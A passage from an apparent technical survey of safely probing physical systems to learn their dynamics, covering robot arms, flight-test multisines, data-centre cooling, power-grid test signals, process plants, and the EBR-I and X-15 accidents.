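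A robot can identify its load before starting the main task. In a simulation in *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (2020), an arm with an unknown load first made exploratory movements within its limits, and headed for the goal only once it had learned enough about its dynamics. With a simpler method that did not account for uncertainty about the load, the arm headed straight for the goal, but it exceeded its limits and never reached the goal.

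Another option is to keep estimating the load during operation. In *Koopman-based Control of a Soft Continuum Manipulator Under Variable Loading Conditions* (2020), a soft robot arm received random commands that changed gradually and then held steady. About once a second, the program estimated the load from the last 2.5 seconds of data and averaged the latest 360 estimates. The researchers tested this with loads of 25, 125 and 225 grams, all new to the program. Averaging reduces noise but slows the response to change. If the arm dropped its load, the old estimates would keep affecting the average for about six minutes.

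Aircraft can also carry unknown loads. *Online Identification using Adaptive Laws and Neural Networks* (2025) analyses a load hung by cables from several quadrotors. If the load's mass and inertia are known exactly and the disturbances are constant, the control errors shrink to zero without any identification. Otherwise, a program that keeps learning in flight can compensate.

Estimated parameters can fit the data and still be physically impossible. *Reproducible Dynamic Parameter Identification for a Low-Cost Robot Arm* (2026) describes 160 identification conditions with precisely specified movements. It requires a model's inertia matrix to be positive definite, which means any movement has positive kinetic energy. The check includes poses the arm never took during identification. A safety filter needs this kind of check because it may have to predict movements that were not part of the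 test.

The harshest change in these trials came in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot* (2025), where researchers deliberately buckled or broke half of a soft robot's actuators halfway through training, in some cases with a bolt cutter. The robot kept learning to balance and did almost as well as an undamaged one. Continued learning can evidently compensate for a large change, but a mask made before the damage could still be wrong afterwards.

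The two race-car methods are less flexible, at least in theory. Both assume that the car's dynamics never change. Like Liu and Khosravi's method, they never readmit a model that earlier data ruled out.

### Small signals in flight

An aircraft can't safely fly on random full-range commands. Flight-test engineers instead add a small computed signal to the commands of the pilot or autopilot and measure the response. Eugene Morelli of NASA developed a well-known way to do this with multisines, which are sums of sine waves:

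u(t) = A₁ sin(2πf₁t + φ₁) + A₂ sin(2πf₂t + φ₂) + …

The frequencies f cover the range in which the aircraft responds, and each wave completes a whole number of cycles during the test. Each control surface gets its own frequencies. A 20-second test with frequencies from 0.1 to 2 cycles per second has room for 39 waves, or 13 each for the elevator, the ailerons and the rudder. Waves of different frequencies are exactly uncorrelated over the whole test, so the engineer can move all three surfaces at once and still tell their effects apart.

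Multisines reveal more than independent random draws of the same size because all of their power falls in the useful range, between 0.1 and 2 cycles per second. Random commands drawn 50 times a second spread their power evenly up to 25 cycles per second, so only 7.6% of it falls in that range. A multisine can therefore deliver the same useful power with a signal only 28% as large.

Random draws also spread their power unevenly across frequencies. In any one test, a given frequency has about a 10% chance of receiving less than a tenth of its average power, so the engineer may learn almost nothing about the system's response there. With a multisine, the engineer sets the power at each frequency exactly.

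The phases φ determine how high the signal peaks. If 13 equal waves all peaked at the same moment, the signal would briefly reach five times its typical (root-mean-square) size. Well-chosen phases can keep the peak below twice that size, which keeps the aircraft closer to steady flight.

The engineer has to know the relevant frequencies in advance to get these benefits. If a wing vibrates at 8 cycles per second, the multisine above won't reveal it. A regular signal could also coincide with a regular disturbance. The engineer can guard against this by starting the signal at a random point in its cycle, which leaves its frequencies and peaks unchanged.

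A typical test begins in steady flight at a chosen speed and altitude. A test signal then moves the control surfaces by a few degrees at most for tens of seconds. The pilot can switch the signal off, and software can remove it if the aircraft's angle, rotation rate or structural load exceeds a set limit. Switching off the signal is enough to end the test because the ordinary controller keeps running throughout, whereas a robot arm under full override needs a backup policy to take over.

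The result applies only near the test conditions. The force from a control surface grows with the square of airspeed, so an aircraft that flies 20% faster gets 44% more force from the same movement. Engineers therefore repeat the test at different speeds, altitudes and weights, and treat each combination as a separate case.

### Who can stop the test

The designs differ in what can interrupt them and in how much the tester has to know beforehand:

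| Trial | What can interrupt it | What the tester needs beforehand | Response to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot (Lupu and colleagues) | A person, for example when cables tangle | Safe joint ranges, strong enough motors | Learning continues |
| Joystick robot (Javed and colleagues) | Current reflex | Current limit | Learning continues |
| SOOPER (Wendl and colleagues) | Backup policy, at any step | Safe backup policy, model with honest uncertainty | Proof assumes none |
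| Sampling-based method (Vignola and colleagues) | Policy check before each run | Safe starting policy, plausible models | Proof assumes none |
| Flight test | Pilot or automatic limits | Steady flight condition, relevant frequencies, safe signal size | New test for each condition |

A reflex triggered by motor current needs the least knowledge and reacts fastest, but it acts only once the motor is under strain. SOOPER can act before a collision if its model is right. The two would work well together on the factory bench, with an emergency stop for the operator. The gatekeeper framework could replace SOOPER if the arm's equations are known.

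### What a few safe runs can prove

If each run has probability p of causing harm, the chance that n independent runs all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is about 3/n when n is large. The exact values are:

| Runs without harm | Upper bound on the chance of harm per run |
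|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 225 | 1.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The sampling-based method's car drove 225 learning episodes. Even if none had gone over budget, the data would be compatible with a chance as high as 1.3% per episode of doing so. That figure assumes the episodes are independent, but all the episodes in a training run share one learning process. If only the three training runs count as independent, the upper bound is 63% per run. For SOOPER's first five training runs, it is 45%.

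Showing that serious harm is rare takes far more runs. At 40 seconds per run, the factory arm would have to run for 33 hours without harm to lower the bound to one in a thousand, and for almost four years to lower it to one in a million. The arm would wear during that time, so the last runs would test it in a different condition from the first. A single harmful run among n runs raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

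Repeated runs on one machine also provide little evidence about other machines of the same model. Suppose one robot arm in ten has a weak gearbox that breaks during its first probe. A tester who picks one arm has a 90% chance of getting a sound one, and could then complete 3,000 harmless runs. Using the formula, the tester would calculate a risk below 0.1%, but the next arm would still have a 10% chance of breaking.

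However, a few runs are enough to reveal harm that occurs often. If half of all runs damage the machine, the chance of seeing damage in at least one of five runs is 97%. Raffin and colleagues saw from one aborted experiment that independent noise was unsuitable for their robot.

A tester can learn more from each run by measuring how close it came to harm. Motor temperature, peak current and the smallest distance to an obstacle all show a shrinking margin before anything breaks. The overheating knee motor took half an hour to reach its cut-off, so a tester watching its temperature could have stopped the run well before then.

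## Probing in operating plants, and what accidents show

Engineers also probe systems that can't be stopped for an experiment, such as power grids and the cooling systems of working data centres. They seldom report how close a test came to causing harm, but their limits and stopping rules show how much disturbance they will accept.

### Three hours on a server floor

*Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that learned to cool a Google server floor from three hours of random commands. The floor has many dozens of air handlers, each with a fan that moves the air and a valve that sets how much chilled water cools it.

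During the three hours, every fan and valve followed its own random walk. Every 30 seconds, the program drew a change v uniformly between −Δ and Δ and set

new command = max(lowest, min(highest, old command + v))

The engineers based the lowest and highest commands on past operating data. Where no such data exist, they suggest starting with a narrow range and gradually widening it. They capped the change at Δ because large jumps may wear out the hardware.

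These limits preserve the randomisation because they depend only on the command's past values, unlike a filter that reacts to temperature. The executed commands therefore stay independent of the weather and the servers' workload.

A random walk moves slowly. If Δ were a tenth of the permitted range, a command would typically need about 300 steps, or two and a half hours, to drift by the width of the range. The program would therefore learn little from one air handler in three hours. But the floor has a regular layout, so the program could use the same parameters for air handlers in matching positions and learn from dozens of random walks at once, which isn't possible with a single robot arm.

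Lazic and colleagues also specified in advance what the program could affect. The temperature in an aisle was taken to depend directly on at most the six closest air handlers, and the program couldn't affect the servers' workload or the temperature of the incoming water. In effect, they wrote the mask by hand and used the random commands to measure the strength of each effect. At one command every 30 seconds, the default probe of Interventional Boundary Discovery would take 11 days.

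The paper describes no backup controller for the exploration period, so the servers' safety depended on the limits on the commands. Aisle temperatures respond slowly, which presumably helped.

To test whether the random commands were worth the trouble, Lazic and colleagues trained the same kind of model on three sets of data and let each model run the floor for about a day:

| Training data | Average cost while on target | Share of data on target |
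|---|---|---|
| 3 hours of random commands | 110.2 | 85.8% |
| A week of records from the ordinary controllers | 117.9 | 77.2% |
| 3 hours of commands the program calculated to be best | 140.4 | 87.9% |

The cost combines fan power and water use. The week of records contained 56 times as much data as the random commands but produced a worse model. The ordinary controllers had kept the cooled air a fixed number of degrees above the incoming water, so a model could predict the air temperature from the water temperature without accounting for the valve.

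The three models ran on different days, so conditions could have drifted between runs. Lazic and colleagues therefore compared costs separately for each combination of cool or warm water and light or heavy workload. The model trained on random commands had the lowest cost in all four.

The savings over the ordinary controllers are less certain, because one day of the new system was compared with a week of the old one. With the same targets, the new system scored 17.9% lower on the program's own cost measure but saved only 6% in money. A version that controlled aisle temperatures directly saved about 9%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites the 17.9% simply as a cost reduction.

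Several later projects avoid random commands or supervise them. The same 2026 paper cites energy savings of 14–21% from using offline reinforcement learning, which learns from existing records, in a working data centre. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) uses a year of records from the Frontier supercomputer to find small changes that people can check. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) keeps exploration but proposes a model of heat flow as a safety filter. *Grid-Interactive Thermal Management of AI Data Centers via Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) lists unsafe exploration as one obstacle to using standard reinforcement learning in critical cooling plants.

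Records can replace a probe only if the commands in them varied enough. Lazic and colleagues also note that drift or rare conditions may require further exploration later, but they didn't test this.

### Test signals in a power grid

In the power grid of western North America, generators in the north and south can swing against each other, so that power surges back and forth over hundreds of miles. Operators need to know how quickly these swings die out, because swings that grow can cause a blackout.

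They measure this in two ways. One is to add a small, known signal to the power on the Pacific DC Intertie, a direct-current line between Oregon and Los Angeles. The other is to switch on the Chief Joseph brake, a large resistor in Washington State that turns electricity into heat. According to Trudnowski (2008), a typical test includes adding signals of 10 to 20 megawatts to the line for 20 to 40 minutes and switching on the brake at 1,400 megawatts for half a second at a time.

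Bonneville Power Administration's *PDCI Probing and Chief Joseph Brake Test Plan* (2025) sets out one evening's schedule. Staff first check the equipment with 10-second steps of 20 megawatts up and down, one 100-second run of the main signal, and a few slow sine waves. They then record the grid's natural noise, apply the main signal for 20 minutes, and switch on the brake five minutes after the signal ends.

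The main signal repeats a 100-second waveform 12 times. The grid should respond the same way each time, while unrelated noise differs, so averaging the repeats shrinks the noise by a factor of √12, or about 3.5. Engineers can therefore use a signal of only 20 megawatts, 0.6% of the line's rated capacity. Hauer, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2009) report in *Use of the WECC WAMS in Wide Area Probing Tests* that a signal of this size roughly doubles the grid's apparent natural noise and hardly interferes with operations. They consider it an effective alternative to the brake.

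The plan has signature lines for four managers. The day before the test, Bonneville notifies the other grid operators in the region. On the day of the test, the test director needs a work permit from the dispatcher, and Bonneville confirms with the regional reliability coordinator that the test can go ahead. Before injecting the signal, the operator checks with both the dispatcher and the test director.

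The plan also requires the grid to be in good condition. Certain transformers must be in service, the line must carry more than 1,000 megawatts, and monitoring software must show no oscillations. If the link between British Columbia and Alberta is in service, the main north–south swing must have a damping of more than 9%, which means that each swing is at most about 57% as large as the one before. If the link is out of service, a different north–south swing must have a damping of more than 5%.

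Staff stop the test immediately if a disturbance occurs while the signal is running. Other reasons to suspend or end it include growing oscillations, a line outside its normal limits, and a frequency below 59.90 cycles per second (normally 60) after a disturbance. The operator at the converter station can object on safety grounds, and operators' other work takes priority over a test when they are especially busy. Few of the methods in earlier sections account for whether people would have time to respond to a problem.

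Under these rules, engineers probe the grid only when its swings die out quickly, so they get no direct measurements from poorly damped conditions, where they would be most useful. A safety filter that keeps the arm away from the cup has the same effect.

Bonneville has run the tests every year since 1999. The 2025 plan schedules testing on one date in June, when melting snow gives the hydroelectric dams plenty of water, and another in September, when thermal plants supply more of the power. The testing therefore covers two rather different grids. Links between regions also go in and out of service, and *Modes of Inter-Area Power Oscillations in the WI*, from WECC, the body that oversees the grid's reliability, recommends further tests and continued monitoring.

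Engineers used larger signals to prepare for a controller that damps swings automatically. They changed the power on the line by up to 125 megawatts, as Trudnowski reports in *Open-loop testing results for the pacific DC intertie wide area damping controller*. The controller had to "do no harm" to the rest of the grid. Before the later tests, in which the controller responded to live measurements, Trudnowski and Donnelly simulated them to look for unsafe operations.

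### Plant-friendly tests

A chemical plant that makes a bad batch during a test loses money even if nothing breaks. Process engineers therefore speak of "plant-friendly" identification. In *"Plant-Friendly" System Identification*, Rivera, Lee and colleagues define this broadly as informative testing that meets the demands of industrial practice. According to Lee, Rivera and Mittelmann (2003), a plant-friendly test signal should be as short as possible, keep valves and pumps away from their limits, avoid large moves, and disturb the product as little as possible.

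They also use the crest factor, which is a signal's peak divided by its typical (root-mean-square) size. The lower the crest factor, the more information the signal gives for the same peak. A signal that jumps between two levels has a crest factor of 1, a sine wave has 1.41, and uniform random draws have 1.73. At the same peak, uniform draws have a third of the two-level signal's power, so they need three times as much data by the earlier formula for a logged signal.

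The requirements conflict with one another and with the need for data. A two-level signal has the best possible crest factor, but every switch crosses the whole range. Smaller moves protect the valves but make the test longer.

Columns that separate liquids by boiling them are harder still, because their inputs can nearly cancel each other. Suppose the purity of the product changes by

u₁ − 0.98u₂

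where u₁ and u₂ are the changes in two inputs. If the engineer raises one input by 1 and lowers the other by 1, purity changes by 1.98. If the engineer raises both by 1, it changes by only 0.02. With measurement noise of 0.1, a single reading is enough to detect the first effect, but the second takes about 200.

Independent random commands work poorly here because they disturb the product strongly and reveal little about the weak effect. Moving both inputs together by a larger amount works better. A joint move of 5 changes purity by only 0.1, and about eight readings are enough to detect it. If the valves can't move that far, the engineer has to run a longer test. Ghosh compares signals designed this way with ordinary steps and waves on models of two such columns, one of them with four inputs and four outputs.

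A mask is easier to obtain than a full model of the column. The engineer needs to detect only the strong effect to learn that the inputs affect purity at all, and a small change in the inputs is enough to show it.

### How the simulated probe compares

The randomised branch of Interventional Boundary Discovery is much rougher than any of these tests:

| Test | Commands | Duration | Main protection |
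|---|---|---|---|
| Server floor | Random walk within the usual range | 3 hours | Limits on range and change |
| Grid, DC line | Known signal of ±20 MW on top of scheduled power | 20 minutes | Conditions for starting, immediate stop |
| Grid, brake | 1,400 MW | Half a second | Short duration, conditions for starting |
| Process plant | Planned moves of limited size | As short as possible | Limits on inputs and product |
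| Simulated probe | Independent draws from the whole permitted range | 16,000 steps | None needed |

Only the server floor comes close to a full override, because random commands replaced the ordinary ones on every fan and valve. Even there, the commands stayed within the usual range and changed gradually.

The grid test suggests that it is better to set a signal's size relative to the natural noise than as a share of the permitted range. Its engineers can detect a signal of 0.6% of the line's capacity because it is about as large as that noise. A tester could likewise record the factory arm's sensors during ordinary work to measure their noise, then begin with random commands just large enough to stand out after averaging. As with any small signal, the tester should log these commands and use the log.

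The field engineers also had an easier task than a tester who starts with unlabelled columns of numbers. They knew roughly which readings would respond and how quickly, and they had years of records showing which commands were normal.

### A reactor test that melted the core

On 29 November 1955, engineers in Idaho melted part of the core of EBR-I, an early breeder reactor (a type of nuclear reactor that produces new fuel as it runs), during a deliberate test of its behaviour. According to Touran (2022), they wanted to understand an unexpected feedback they had seen earlier. They had already measured the reactor's response by making its power oscillate at several levels.

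The final experiment was meant to heat the fuel to about 500 °C. According to a history from Idaho National Laboratory, the director shut off the flow of coolant and disconnected the mechanism that would have shut the reactor down before the fuel got that hot. He had warned the Atomic Energy Commission that a badly timed shutdown could melt the core. The plan was to start at a few watts, let the power rise, and shut the reactor down at 1,500 kilowatts, or sooner if the power was growing too fast.

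The power rose faster than expected. When ordered to stop, the operator pressed the slow shutdown button instead of the fast one. EBSCO's *Meltdown Occurs in the First Breeder Reactor* reports that the core passed 1,100 °C and nearly half of the fuel melted, with no reported radiation exposure.

The delay mattered more the faster the power grew. If power grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every τ seconds, a two-second delay multiplies it by e^(2/τ). The test began with τ at about a minute, when such a delay would have added only 3%. If τ had fallen to one second, the same delay would have multiplied the power by more than seven. How fast the operator had to react therefore depended on the feedback that the experimenters were trying to measure.

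This accident is closer to a probing phase than most. The experimenters changed a system's inputs to learn how it responds, and they removed a safety mechanism because it would have kept them from collecting the data. Their backup policy relied on a person choosing the right button within seconds. A tester who disables a filter to get better data takes the same kind of risk. However, the reactor test used no random commands, and an arm can't heat itself out of control as the reactor did.

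### The X-15 and its adaptive controller

The X-15 was a rocket plane that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. On 15 November 1967, one of the three aircraft broke up on flight 3-65-97, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls this the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

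The aircraft's controller, the MH-96, compared the rotation the pilot asked for with the actual rotation and moved the control surfaces in proportion to the difference. The gain sets how far they move for a given difference. The aircraft is sluggish if the gain is too low and oscillates if it is too high. The best gain differs greatly between thick air and the edge of space.

The MH-96 found this value without measuring the air. It raised the gain until a small oscillation began, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation below a set size. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* (2008), reconstruct the rule as

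y = |control signal near 0.5 cycles per second| − threshold

When y is positive, the gain falls. When it is negative, the gain rises.

This rule works only if the oscillation depends on the gain alone, but other disturbances affected it too. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that pilot commands, turbulence, vibration and electrical noise often pushed the gain too low. On one flight, electrical noise degraded control so much that the pilot switched to manual thrusters.

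The gain could also rise too far. Large, slow commands could drive the electronics to their limits and hide the oscillation, so the controller kept raising the gain until the aircraft became unstable. On two flights, the pilot briefly lost control of roll because pitch commands had used up the movement of the tail surfaces, which controlled both pitch and roll.

NASA still judged the adaptive aircraft better than the other two for flights out of the atmosphere, and pilots often didn't notice when the gain was wrong.

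### Flight 3-65-97

Barshi, Statler and Orr give a timeline of the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, sparks from an experiment's motor began to disturb the electrical system. The disturbance lasted nearly three minutes. Adams reported warning lights and later the loss of two dampers, which steady the aircraft in pitch and roll. Ground control kept telling him he was looking good, and he continued with the planned experiments while the aircraft's heading drifted.

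Just under four minutes after launch, Adams reported a spin. The aircraft came out of it half a minute later in an upside-down dive. Seven seconds after that, the controller began to swing the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds later.

The adaptive controller therefore contributed to the last stage of the accident, but Barshi and colleagues trace its start to the motor. They conclude that loads from the swinging surfaces destroyed the aircraft, and that Adams would probably have prevented those loads by switching the adaptive system off when he took manual control, as the procedure required. They also think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions appeared, and they blame a key instrument that showed different information in two modes. NASA (2015) adds that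 the motor had flown safely at lower altitudes, so engineers assumed it would be safe everywhere.

The pilot's condition is disputed. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the original investigation named vertigo as a contributing factor. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the climb or the experiments.

Dydek and colleagues tried to reproduce the accident in a simulation by cutting the effectiveness of one tail surface by 80%. The simulated aircraft drifted, spun and dived, and its controller oscillated, but unlike the real aircraft, it didn't recover from the spin. They also designed a modern adaptive controller that survived the same failure, and conclude that it would have made all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safe. That conclusion goes well beyond their evidence, because they simulated a permanent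 loss of effectiveness on one side, whereas the timeline shows an electrical disturbance that ended shortly before Adams reported the spin.

The analogy with a probing phase is limited, because nobody replaced Adams's commands with random ones or added a test signal to them. The "traverse probe" experiment that failed was an instrument for measuring shock waves. The accident does show what can happen when a controller attributes a signal to its own actions although other things also cause it. Logged random signals would help with that problem, but they wouldn't have stopped the sparks or made ground control abort the flight.

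The accident also shows the value of the grid operators' stopping rule. They end a grid test as soon as there is an electrical disturbance, whereas Adams continued his experiments for more than two minutes.

### What the records leave out

A single accident shows that something can happen but not how often. The adaptive X-15 made 65 of the programme's 199 flights. If all three aircraft had been equally dangerous, the one fatal flight would still have had a 33% chance of being among those 65. The accident count alone is therefore weak evidence that adaptation made the aircraft more dangerous. The case against the MH-96 rests on the known faults in its gain rule.

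Successful tests have the opposite problem, because engineers have more reason to publish them. If 10% of probes caused harm, and engineers published every harmless probe but only one in five harmful ones, only about 2% of the published probes would be harmful.

Aborted tests can disappear from the record. Bonneville Power Administration's *System News & Studies* page lists plans for its main series of grid tests from 13 years between 2005 and 2025, but only one summary report, from August 2008. Researchers have published results elsewhere, so a missing summary doesn't mean a test went badly. But without a summary, the page doesn't show whether staff completed a test or stopped it early.

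Even a well-known accident can leave a poor public record. Idaho National Laboratory says that critics attacked the secrecy after the EBR-I meltdown, and that the public paid little attention when its cause was later discovered. Engineers still used what they had learned to give the reactor a new core in 1957, with spacers to hold the fuel rigid.

Reports of success also vary in what they measure. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that studies of data centres rarely link prediction accuracy to the energy actually saved. Lazic and colleagues measured costs on a working floor, but they describe only one site and don't report how close any aisle came to overheating during the three hours of random commands.
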